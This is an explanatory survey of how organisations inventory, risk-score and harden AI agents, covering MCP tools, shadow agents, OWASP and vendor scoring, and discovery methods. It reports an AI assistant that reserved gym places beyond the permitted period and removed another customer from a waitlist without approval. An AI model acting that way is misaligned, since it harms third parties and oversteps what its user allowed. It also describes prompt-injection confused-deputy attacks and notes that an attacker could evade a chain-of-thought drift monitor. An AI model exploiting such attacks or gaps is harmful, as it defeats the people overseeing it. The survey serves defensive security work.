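# Continuous discovery, risk assessment and hardening of AI agents

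## What counts as an AI agent asset, and two ways of securing it

An AI agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to send mail, search a database or run a command. Organisations now run many agents, and staff can often set one up without approval. Security teams therefore have to find out which agents exist and what each can do before they can defend them. Continuous discovery, risk assessment and hardening is one way to organise that work. Software searches for agents and their tools and ranks them by the harm they could do, the security team tightens the permissions of the highest-ranked ones, and the search starts again. The main alternative is a single security review before launch.

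### How an agent reaches its tools

A person, or an automatic trigger such as an arriving email, gives the agent a task. The program around the model sends the model the task and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with particular inputs. If it requests a tool call, the program makes the call, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the parts around the model as tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Some agents also start sub-agents.

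Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source had previously needed its own connector. An MCP server is a program that offers tools any agent built for the protocol can use. It may run on the same machine as the agent or elsewhere on a network. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described the first working version, in which a desktop application starts local servers and exchanges messages with them. By July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits. This is the project's own figure, and automated software builds inflate download counts, so it is evidence of wide use but not of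 how many agents exist.

The agent's client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a formal definition of its inputs. The model picks a tool from those descriptions, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. The Model Context Protocol specification allows the list to change over time. It recommends but does not require that a server supporting change notices send one when its list changes, and only clients that have opened a channel for such notices receive it. The July 2026 version also lets a server specify how long clients may keep a stored copy of the list. If someone rewrites the code behind a tool but leaves its name and description alone, the list stays the same, so the specification does not call for a notice.

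Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, for doing one kind of task. Unlike a tool, a skill works mostly by changing what the model reads.

A model has no account of its own, so each call must carry a credential that belongs to someone or something else. Often this is a token that a user has granted. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names OAuth as MCP's primary method of authorising access. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give software limited access without handing over a password. In other cases the agent holds a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token used by software rather than by a person. In both cases, the system receiving the request can check the credential but not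 the reason for the request.

Prompt injection is dangerous because an attacker who plants text in something the agent will read can get the model to make calls with the permissions of whoever gave the agent its access. Security engineers call a trusted program misused in this way a "confused deputy". An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, reserved places beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not undo it.

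### What an inventory record holds

An agent asset is an agent, or anything it depends on that a security team can list and secure: tools, servers, skills, credentials, the model, memory and configuration. The definition is broad because the danger often comes from a combination of assets. A tool that reads incoming mail and a tool that looks up customers are each fairly harmless until the same agent has both. On these grounds, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that safety and security emerge from the interaction of models, tools and data and are not fixed properties of a model. Microsoft, which sells software for securing agents, uses a similar list of layers and adds guardrails and identities.

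The inventory is the maintained list of these assets. No standard yet defines what an entry should contain. Booth and colleagues asked the public which metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with the task. NIST's page for the same project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still marked "Soliciting Comments". One vendor's list, in DataRobot's *Shadow agents*, covers agents, owners, tools, data sources and permissions. A record that supports repeated checking needs more than this, especially a version for each part and the date the agent was last seen running.

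For example, a customer-support agent at a fictional online retailer reads mail from customers, queries a customer database through one MCP server and proposes refunds through another. A staff member approves or rejects each refund. The agent's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Purpose | Read customers' mail, look up their orders, propose refunds for staff to approve |
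| Model | Commercial language model, reached over the internet |
| Tools | Read mail; find customer; list orders; propose refund |
| MCP servers | Customer-database server, which the retailer runs itself; refund server, which a payment company runs remotely |
| Skills | Refund policy, with a short script that works out the amount due |
| Credentials | Token for the support mailbox, read only; database account, read only; payment key that allows proposals but no payments |
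| Reachable data | The support mailbox; names, addresses and orders of all customers |
| Version | Agent configuration 14; database server 2.3; refund server 1.8; skill 5; a stored copy of every tool description |
| Last seen | 6 October 2026, in the mail server's log |

The owner field identifies the person to call when something looks wrong. The team can use the agent's purpose to judge whether its permissions are too broad. For example, an agent that answers one customer at a time arguably shouldn't have access to every customer's records. The credentials field lists what to revoke in an emergency. A last-seen date from months ago suggests that the agent has been abandoned, and its keys may still work.

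The version field is there to track drift, meaning any change to an agent, tool or permission after its review. If the payment company adds an "issue refund" tool to its server that pays out immediately, the retailer's record is out of date even though nobody at the retailer changed anything. Drift can also start within the retailer, when a developer replaces the model with a newer one or an administrator expands the database account's permissions for an afternoon's work and forgets to restore them.

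A shadow agent is one in use that the organisation has neither approved nor listed, so it has no record that could go stale or be compared with anything. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* distinguishes a reasonable sense of what is running, which is enough for daily operations, from confidence that someone has identified every agent, authorised or not.

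### The cycle, step by step

The first step is discovery, in which software looks for agents and their tools in places such as configuration files, cloud accounts and network traffic, and compares what it finds with the inventory. In the example, it requests the current tool list from the refund server and finds a tool that is not in the record. For agents themselves, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry, periodically reconciling it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not in the registry.

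A risk score is a number or grade that ranks an agent by the harm it could do and how exposed it is, so that people can decide what to deal with first. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as the likelihood and severity of a harm, given a hazard or threat and conditioned on context and controls. Context and controls matter in practice. The new refund tool is a serious risk if the agent's payment key can use it, but a minor one if the payment company would reject the call. Commercial products apply similar logic to combinations of tools. Microsoft says its Defender product flags agents that combine high autonomy with a high risk of prompt injection from outside data.

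Hardening reduces what an agent can be made to do. The retailer could block the new tool in the agent's configuration, confirm that the payment key covers only proposals, and restrict the database account to the customer whose ticket is open. Microsoft advises adding human approval for agents that act with a lot of freedom on untrusted input. The six agencies suggest keeping an allow list of tools and versions, checking regularly that each remains secure, and issuing credentials only at the moment of a privileged action. The practice becomes dynamic hardening when the team repeats such measures or triggers them as the agent, its tools or the known attacks change.

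The last step of each round is re-checking, which is easy to skip. Someone has to try the blocked call with the agent's own credential to confirm that it fails, then run an ordinary refund to confirm that it still works, because a fix can break the agent's normal work. They then update the version numbers in the record. Hardening changes the system, so a cycle that skips this step causes some of the drift it is meant to catch.

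The simplest trigger for a new round is a schedule. It needs no warning, but with a weekly scan, a change that can happen at any time goes undetected for three and a half days on average and seven at most. Detecting a change can start a round sooner. MCP's rules on change notices are loose, so it is safer for a client to fetch the tool list again and compare it with a stored copy. A newly published attack is a reason to look again even when the agent hasn't changed, because its exposure has risen. The last trigger is an incident, for which the agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This gives people time to find out what happened.

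Sources divide the cycle differently. Ghosh and colleagues have one phase for discovering and evaluating risks and another for mitigation, defence and continuous monitoring. Microsoft's Defender documentation divides the cycle into discovery, posture management (finding misconfigurations and excessive permissions), detection and blocking, and investigation. Defender's features for agents are still in preview. Such documentation is good evidence of what a vendor offers to do, but it contains no measurement of how many agents the product misses.

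### The one-off audit

A one-off audit is a security review done once, before deployment, and not repeated when the system changes. It covers one version of the system and an agreed set of threats. The auditors read the configuration and permissions, question the owner, list the ways an attacker might get in, and often red-team the agent (attack it with permission, to test it) in a closed test environment. They then approve the launch, refuse it or set conditions.

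An audit before launch is more than the formality that supporters of continuous methods sometimes consider it. A scanner can report that the support agent has access to every customer's record, but an auditor can also ask why and refuse to accept that it was quicker to set up that way. The auditor can also ask whether the retailer needs an agent here at all, and the agencies' guidance advises organisations to consider other solutions, including getting rid of low-value processes. The power to stop a launch is valuable too, because nobody depends on the agent yet and refusal causes little disruption. Six months later, removing a permission may halt the support desk, and the security team will have to argue for the change.

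The weak point is the assumption that the system under review is the system that will run. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions "only at initial deployment". Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The scenario illustrates the risk but is not evidence of how often such attacks happen.

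In a companion scenario closer to the retailer's agent, an agent that sorts support tickets receives a third-party scheduling component with broad access and no thorough privilege review. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, and the damage spreads to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request afresh would have helped, as would a competent audit of the component before anyone connected it.

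Auditors can also make their assumption safer by insisting on an allow list of four named tools before launch. The payment company's "issue refund" tool then never reaches the model, so no later scan has to find it. Fixed versions also help with software that the retailer runs itself, but they help much less with a remote server, whose operator can change what a tool does without renaming it.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that a language model may take actions nobody defined in advance, which makes testing fundamentally harder than with deterministic software. This limits both approaches. Even if an agent never drifts, an audit observes only a sample of what it might do. Repeated testing enlarges the sample, but a weak test will keep missing the same problems however often it is run.

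### Repeating, monitoring and changing defences

"Continuous" security can mean repeating an audit, monitoring behaviour or changing the defences, and discussions often conflate the three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list regular red teaming, runtime monitoring and adaptive defences as separate practices. If the retailer audits its support agent every quarter, the auditors will find the new refund tool, but perhaps three months after it appeared. Monitoring is faster and might show forty refunds going out in an hour, but it doesn't stop them, and by then the money has started to move. Changing the defences, for example by removing the key's permission to make payments, prevents the loss even if nobody is watching, but it doesn't protect against dangers that nobody has thought of.

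Products and official advice usually combine the two approaches. Microsoft's runtime protection inspects tool calls and can block them before they execute, so it both monitors and defends. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring in a single list. Combining measures is sensible in practice, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. A trial in which a monitor spots attacks is evidence for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether a weekly scan of permissions would have helped. If an organisation adopts all the measures at once and then has fewer incidents, nobody can tell which of them caused the drop.

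Comparing the cycle with the one-off audit therefore means asking which failures each one catches, what resources each needs, and what evidence supports the answers. From the definitions alone, an audit should do best on flaws that exist at launch and take judgement to recognise. It cannot catch later drift unless its conditions blocked the change in advance, and it misses any agent that nobody submits for review. The cycle should do better on drift and shadow agents, as long as its discovery works. An audit takes skilled people for a limited time, while a cycle has no end date, needs a scanner with broad read access, and produces alerts that somebody must sort and fixes that sometimes break working agents. The size of these effects has to be measured, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell the scanners.

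## Models of an agent's risk and how it changes

A security team that has just found three hundred agents can't examine them all in one week, so it has to rank them and revise the ranking as the agents change. Possible harm is the obvious starting point. The retailer's support agent can expose every customer's address, while an agent that fills in a status dashboard can at worst show a wrong figure. Autonomy matters because a person who approves each action can stop a bad one. Tools determine what form the harm can take. Losing control of a tool that pays refunds is worse than losing control of one that proposes them. Exposure, meaning how easily an attacker can put text in front of the agent, is high for any agent that reads mail from strangers. A known weakness, such as a published flaw in an MCP server, saves the attacker work. Links to other agents spread the damage, because an agent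 that relies on another's output can act on its mistakes.

Existing schemes weigh these things differently. Some rate a whole agent, while others rate a single weakness or a recommended repair.

### A score from impact, autonomy and tools

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) give a complete formula for a whole agent's risk. They wrote it for banks and other financial firms, which already keep inventories of predictive models such as credit scorecards and assign each model to a tier.

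The formula has three inputs. One is impact (I), a score from 1 to 10 for the greatest financial or operational harm that a wrong or attacker-induced output could cause. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The agent's business owner chooses the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

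A, for autonomy, runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. At 3, someone reviews the action logs each day, and at 4 people see only the exceptions. At 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

T is a weighted count of tools. A tool that only reads internal data counts 0.5, and one that reads from an outside service counts 1. A tool that makes reversible changes counts 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a bank transfer, counts 5. The formula caps the total at 20:

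R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × min(T, 20)

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 75% of that (28.5) are in Tier 1, those that score at least 40% (15.2) are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. The tier determines how much testing an agent gets. A Tier 1 agent must pass prompt-injection tests and tests of extreme inputs to its tools before it may run, while a Tier 3 agent needs only a check on the spread of its outputs.

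The support agent's record lists four tools. Three read internal data (0.5 each) and the fourth proposes refunds, which staff can reject (2.5), so T is 4. Suppose the owner sets I at 7, because the agent can reach all customer records, and A at 3, because it looks things up without asking and a supervisor reads the log each day. The support desk then adds three tools: one drafts replies for staff to send (2.5), one tracks parcels through a courier's service (1) and one checks stock (0.5). Months later, the supervisor starts reading only the exceptions, and the agent gains a tool that checks addresses with an outside service.

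| Support agent | I | A | T | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the four tools in its record | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14.2 | 3 |
| With three more tools | 7 | 3 | 8 | 15.8 | 2 |
| With less review and an address checker | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20.4 | 2 |
| With a tool that pays refunds at once | 7 | 4 | 14 | 22.4 | 2 |

The score rises by 4.6 points between the second and third rows, with 4.2 from the loss of daily review and 0.4 from the address checker. The tier stays the same, so the required tests do too. The immediate-refund tool in the last row is probably the most dangerous change, but it adds only 2 points unless the owner also raises I.

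Adding tools can lift an agent's tier if its score is near a boundary, although Narayanan and Nagaraj's abstract claims to prove that tool breadth alone never can. Their proof shows only that an agent with almost no impact or autonomy can't leave Tier 3 however many tools it has, because tools contribute at most 8 points. Five more read-only internal lookups would have taken the support agent from 14.2 to 15.2, the lowest score in Tier 2. Seven of the 17 simulated agents in their inventory would drop a tier if tools contributed no points.

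### Passing risk from one agent to another

Narayanan and Nagaraj handle links between agents separately from the score. They draw the inventory as a graph in which an arrow runs from each agent to every agent that uses its output or calls it as a tool. The graph can't contain loops, so where agents feed back into each other, Narayanan and Nagaraj make a separate copy of each agent for every pass around the loop and set a maximum number of passes.

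The procedure first runs each agent's behavioural test and marks the failures. It then works through the graph in order and blocks every agent that has a failed agent anywhere upstream, even if the agent passed its own test. Each failed agent upstream adds 15 points to an agent's score, and each blocked one adds 5. Responders can use the score to see how deep in the chain an agent sits. The score doesn't affect the decision to block, because a rule that blocked every agent above a certain score would shut down the most important agents even when nothing had gone wrong.

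The simulation forced an agent that executes trades to fail. Six of the other 16 agents depended on it directly or indirectly, and the procedure blocked those six and left ten running. The score of an agent that warns of breached trading limits rose from 16.4 to 36.4 points because it had one failed and one blocked agent upstream. The blocking rule guarantees this outcome, so the simulation confirms that the code follows the rule. It involved no language model, working agents or attack, and it can't show whether real failures spread along such dependencies.

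The rule also completely blocks an agent that formats reports from two sources, even though one of the sources is sound. A false alarm about the trading agent would halt the same six agents as a real failure. The graph contains only the dependencies declared in the agents' configuration files, so the rule does not pass risk along undeclared links.

The direction of the arrows causes another problem. Microsoft treats coordinator agents, which direct other agents, as especially attractive targets because whoever takes over a coordinator can misuse every agent under it. In the graph, however, a coordinator that calls its sub-agents as tools sits downstream of them, so they would keep running if it failed. They are blocked only if the inventory also records that they act on the coordinator's instructions, which creates one of the loops that must be unrolled.

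### Detecting drift

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose detecting configuration changes by direct comparison. Software computes a short fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions and compares it with the registered one, by default at every call for Tier 1, daily for Tier 2 and weekly for Tier 3. It also checks with the model's provider which version is running, hourly for Tier 1, daily for Tier 2 and weekly for Tier 3. A new model version suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. The support agent's tier therefore affects how long altered instructions could go unnoticed: a week at 14.2 points (Tier 3) or a day at 15.8 (Tier 2).

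The authors also look for changes in how an agent reasons. Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A second model turns each of these texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning. The team averages the embeddings from a set of approved test runs, at least 500 for a Tier 1 agent, 200 for Tier 2 and 50 for Tier 3, after people have read at least a tenth of the texts. The authors call this average the Golden Path. Once the agent is in use, the software averages its most recent runs (100 of them in the simulation) and calculates

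D = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

D is 0 when both averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

Two averages from an unchanged agent will differ slightly by chance, so D needs a threshold. For a Tier 1 agent, the software draws one random sample of 500 and another of 100 from the approved runs, calculates D between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these results exceed. The sample sizes have to match those in real use. A common shortcut is to split the 500 approved runs into two halves of 250, but an average of 250 runs varies less than an average of 100, so the threshold comes out too low. In the simulation, the shortcut raised false alarms for roughly 90% of unchanged Tier 1 agents. The problem comes from the sample sizes, so it should also occur with real agents.

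If D exceeds the threshold by no more than 50%, a person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. If D is higher, or if nobody resolves the case in time (two days for Tier 1), the system quarantines the agent and blocks everything downstream.

In the simulation, the monitor perfectly separated the seven agents with drift from the ten unchanged ones. The agents with drift had values of D between 3.3 and 8.3 times their thresholds, and the unchanged agents had values between about 0.6 and 0.9 times theirs. But the simulation used artificial embeddings and added drift of a size the paper describes as a substantial displacement, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle gradual or slight change. The lack of false alarms was also partly luck. The simulation's settings allow false-alarm rates of 5% in Tier 1, 1% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. If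 errors are independent, ten unchanged agents spread over the tiers as in the simulation should produce at least one false alarm in about 45% of rounds.

Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer, and that an attacker who knows the Golden Path could misuse an agent while keeping D below the threshold. D can also miss changes outside the agent. If the payment company rewrote the code behind "propose refund" so that it paid out immediately, the agent might reason exactly as before, leaving D unchanged.

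### OWASP's score for weaknesses in agents

AIVSS is a scoring system from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It starts from known weaknesses and rates one weakness in one agent at a time, so an agent can have several scores. Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced the current version, 0.8, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP publishes AIVSS with partners that include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

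The assessor first rates the weakness with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. AIVSS then adds an uplift for the agent's characteristics. There are ten of these:

- autonomy
- the reach of its tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory across sessions
- the ability to change identity
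- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

Each counts 0, 0.5 or 1, so their sum is at most 10.

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. If the assessor has no evidence, OWASP prescribes cautious values of 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor.

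In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually shifts its goal, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The assistant scores 1 on six characteristics and 0.5 on autonomy, for a sum of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1, or High. When the uplift is much larger than the original score, as it is here, OWASP recommends restricting the agent as well as patching the flaw. If the owner removed the assistant's long-term memory, the sum would fall to 5.5 and the score to 6.3, which is Medium. Owners can therefore use the formula to find which form of hardening would lower the score most.

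It is less good at telling serious weaknesses from minor ones. In the same assistant, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would still come out at 6.3, so every possible flaw scores between 6.3 and 10. OWASP's ten worked examples start in four CVSS bands, from Low to Critical, but seven end up rated Critical and three High. This is partly expected, because the examples illustrate risks that OWASP considers central and all assume weak defences. But a team whose findings are all rated High or Critical still can't tell which to fix first.

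The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. Strong defences reduce a score of 10 to 6.7, so one judgement about the defences can move a finding two bands, from Critical to Medium. OWASP describes the multiplier of 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed to use until organisations report how well mitigations work.

OWASP wants teams to repeat the AIVSS assessment whenever they add an agent, tool, model or memory store, when new kinds of attack appear, and at regular risk reviews.

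### Vendors' grades

Commercial products mostly report grades. Lakera's *Agent Risk Assessment* rates each agent from Low to Critical and lists the findings behind the rating. A finding's severity depends on how much damage it could do, what else an attacker would need, whether an effective control such as human approval is still in place, and how certain the finding is. An agent published without authentication is rated High because an attacker needs nothing else. A tool that can write data is rated Medium, and an inactive agent is rated Low. For published software flaws, Lakera uses the CVSS score.

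Lakera raises the grade when certain findings occur together, rather than adding findings up. Its main example is an agent that can read confidential data, takes in untrusted content and can send information outside. Together these abilities give an attacker a complete route for stealing data. The support agent already has the first two, so a tool that sends replies directly to customers could make it Critical. The same tool would add at most 2 points in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, taking the agent from 15.8 to no more than 17.8, still in Tier 2. Lakera's approach suits this danger better because a sum treats each tool separately.

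Microsoft has two ratings that are easy to confuse. Defender for Cloud, its product for finding weak configurations, grades recommended repairs by exposure, the sensitivity of the data, how easily an attacker could exploit the problem, and how far they could move from there to other systems. It also considers whether the problem lies on an attack path, a chain of steps such as one from an internet-facing interface to an agent with access to sensitive data. The other rating comes from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and concerns an agent's current behavior. Microsoft lists signals such as spikes in sign-ins, failed access attempts, and use of resources outside the agent's normal pattern. AdminDroid, a software vendor, describes the resulting grades as degrees of confidence that someone has compromised the agent.

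| Rating | What it grades | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | An agent, from its configuration and components | Critical, High, Medium, Low |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | A recommended repair, in its surroundings | Critical, High, Medium, Low, Not evaluated |
| Microsoft Entra | An agent's recent behaviour | High, Medium, Low |

The same agent can therefore be rated High in one product and Low in another without either being wrong. A badly configured agent that nobody has attacked should rate high in Defender and low in Entra. The ratings should be reversed for a well-configured agent whose token a thief is using. A policy managed by Microsoft automatically blocks agents that Entra rates as high-risk, and when an administrator confirms a compromise, Microsoft sets the agent's risk to High. Lakera excludes live behaviour from its assessment and sells a separate product for it.

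Outsiders can't recalculate these grades as they can the results of the two formulas. Microsoft says it judges an agent's exposure to prompt injection from the agent's combination of tools and the possible impact of misuse, but it doesn't give weights for these factors. Lakera's four considerations are clearer, though someone still has to decide how much each one counts in a given case.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

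The levels of autonomy in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but nobody has measured the distances between them. Multiplying by them can therefore produce rankings that depend on how the levels are numbered. For example, if two agents have the same tools, and one has I = 9 and A = 2 while the other has I = 5 and A = 4, the products are 18 and 20, so the second agent ranks higher. Numbering the five levels 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 would keep their order but change the products to 27 and 25, so the first agent would rank higher.

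OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells users never to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. This is sensible advice, but the formula itself adds and multiplies CVSS scores and three-step ratings, which are also ordinal. For this reason, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool that uses the same ten characteristics, sorts findings into groups and does no arithmetic with CVSS scores. OWASP is also working on decision trees, which would lead an assessor to an action through a series of questions.

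The weights are also open to dispute. Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory includes an agent that indexes company logs with 60 read-only tools. It scores 9.2, well inside Tier 3, and they present this result as a success for their formula. If impact and autonomy had a weight of 0.4 and tools 0.6, with the tier boundaries at the same percentages of the maximum, the indexer would land exactly on the boundary of Tier 2. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't derive their weights from any record of losses, and they describe the cap of 20 as a choice for the simulation that a real firm would have to calibrate.

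The cap prevents the indexer's sixty harmless tools from outweighing a trading agent's few dangerous ones, but it also means that sixty log readers and four tools for making bank transfers both give T = 20. If someone gave the indexer a bank-transfer tool, its score would remain 9.2 until a person reconsidered its impact. The formula therefore doesn't help detect a dangerous addition to a large toolset, where it is hardest to spot by eye.

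Agents that nobody has listed have no score. Like the six agencies, Narayanan and Nagaraj would shut unlisted agents out, but this works only on systems that check the inventory first, and an agent on an employee's laptop may not use one. Products differ in which agents they cover. Microsoft includes agents managed through its Agent 365 service and local agents that it finds on employees' devices. It also keeps successive snapshots of each managed agent, so a team can compare its configuration over time. For agents that are listed but poorly documented, Lakera shows what it couldn't assess, and Defender has a "Not evaluated" level. Both are better than a low score based on blank fields. A stricter policy would treat an unknown agent as having I = 10 and A = 5, which puts it in Tier 1 until someone has looked at it.

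The most serious gap is validation. None of the documents behind these schemes reports rating a large number of agents and later checking whether those with high scores suffered more incidents. Such a test would be hard to carry out because serious incidents are rare, and because teams fix the highest-scoring agents first, which makes a good score look like a poor predictor. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, a news summary of a separate OWASP report, offers indirect evidence that the number of security advisories appears to depend on adoption and community activity as well as autonomy. Advisories are a poor substitute for incidents, since researchers look hardest at popular software. Still, popularity may affect which agents attackers target, and neither formula includes it.

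Defenders of scoring can reply that without a rough ranking, a team often deals with whichever agent someone complained about last. Much of a ranking also stays the same despite the objections. The trading agent in the simulation has higher values than the dashboard agent for impact, autonomy and tools, so it ranks higher whatever numbers a team gives the levels and whatever positive weights it gives the inputs. The order is in doubt when one agent is higher on one input and lower on another. In those cases, a team would do better to use a few broad groups and let someone who knows the agents decide the order within each group.

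For the same reason, scores are a good way to track one agent over time. When the support agent went from A = 3 and T = 8 to A = 4 and T = 9, both inputs rose, so its risk as the formula defines it certainly increased, even if the figure of 4.6 points means little. If the team had instead given the agent more autonomy but taken away its refund tool, whether the score rose or fell would depend on the weights.

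Rescoring an agent also requires people to reassess its impact. Software can recalculate T whenever a tool list changes, but a business owner estimates impact and another person countersigns the estimate. Unless they review it, a new score may still rely on an estimate of harm made before the agent was launched, as a one-off audit does.

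## Tests of how well agents can be discovered

To find agents missing from the inventory, security teams can look in six main places: the lists that agent platforms keep, the accounts and keys that agents use, sensors on laptops and servers, network traffic, configuration files, and source code. Vendors rarely publish how many agents their tools miss. Canale and Soulis tried to measure this in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) by building a detector for Windows laptops and running it against a small set of artificial agents.

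### Six places to look

Agents are easiest to find on a platform that keeps its own list of them. Microsoft says that Defender, with the right licences, detects every custom agent an organisation has built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building service. The records are detailed because the platform already holds each agent's configuration, including its model, version, tools and MCP servers. But the list covers only that platform, so if a developer at the retailer rebuilt the support agent as a Python script on a laptop, Copilot Studio would have no record of it.

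The script would still have to log in to the mailbox and the database. Tokens, service accounts, API keys and the consents that users give to apps are therefore possible traces of an agent, and they also show what it can reach. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that non-human identities outnumber people many times over and are less well governed. It gives the example of a service account that someone created for a project and forgot, which remains a permanent route to customer data. A key also doesn't show what kind of program holds it, since a nightly backup job and an agent can use identical keys. An agent that works through its user's own login appears in the logs as that user.

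An endpoint sensor is software on a laptop or server that records which programs run there. Microsoft lists 23 local agents that Defender can discover on Windows, from coding assistants to desktop apps, along with the MCP servers in their configuration. The list does not include home-made scripts. Microsoft says in a separate post that Defender also covers macOS and shows risky settings such as "auto-approve", which lets an agent act without asking. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so someone who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders has one entry in the inventory, even though the projects may give the agent different tools. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reported in June that the feature would require Plan 2, one of the more specific Defender licences.

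Alibaba Cloud's *AI assets* describes a similar search on servers, covering machines, disk snapshots and cloud products. The search can run with or without an installed client, and it also looks for unencrypted AI keys. Many of the items it recognises are engines for running models or databases for searching text. Finding one suggests that an agent may be present, but someone still has to check whether there is one and what it does.

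Network monitoring can discover an agent that has no installer and no entry on any platform, as long as the agent contacts a model over the internet. Microsoft offers this kind of discovery as a preview in Entra Global Secure Access, which labels an agent as managed if the organisation has registered it with Microsoft's identity service and as a shadow agent otherwise. Canale and Soulis point out that a network monitor normally records a connection but not the program that made it, misses laptops outside the company network, and records nothing when the model runs on the laptop itself. Microsoft avoids the first two problems by requiring a client on each laptop. It also requires inspection of TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections. The product is therefore partly an endpoint sensor, and it can't discover local agents on a laptop without the client.

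*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies agents from the metadata of encrypted traffic, without decrypting it. Canale and Soulis give its F1 score as 0.866. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of real cases found). The classifier outputs a probability and does not identify the process or user involved. It also needs training on each agent's traffic.

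Configuration files show which MCP servers a user has connected to an agent, even when the agent isn't running. But they may be out of date or omit tools that the developer defined in code. *$\lambda_A$* (2026) tested a program that checks agent configurations for errors. The program's precision was 54% with configuration files alone, and at least 96% when it could also read the accompanying Python code. Precision rose most for CrewAI, a framework whose tools are always in the Python code, from 5% to 100%. These results suggest that an inventory built from configuration files will often have gaps, though the paper did not test discovery itself.

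Source code gives the fullest picture of what an agent could do. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,399 agent programs without running them. Its software recognises agent components written in five common frameworks, then draws a graph of which components belong together, which agent can call which tool, and where information can flow. In the paper's example, an agent that searches the web can hand its work to another that sends email. Ordinary code analysis can miss this link because the framework creates it without a normal function call. Across the collection, the software found 238 cases in which untrusted text might reach a powerful tool.

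The graph includes everything the program permits, so it may contain paths the agent never takes. Wang and colleagues also leave out finished products such as Claude Code and agents that people assemble with little or no code. A program in a repository may also never have run. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) therefore treats code, deployments and credentials as claims that differ in reliability, and calls an agent that nobody deploys "not a governance problem". That is mostly right, but abandoned code can still contain a working key.

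### Combining the sources

Microsoft and Astrix, which specialises in non-human identities, both combine several of these sources. Microsoft says its Defender inventory also covers cloud agents on supported competitors' platforms, and lists cloud and local agents on separate tabs. The network-based list is in a different product.

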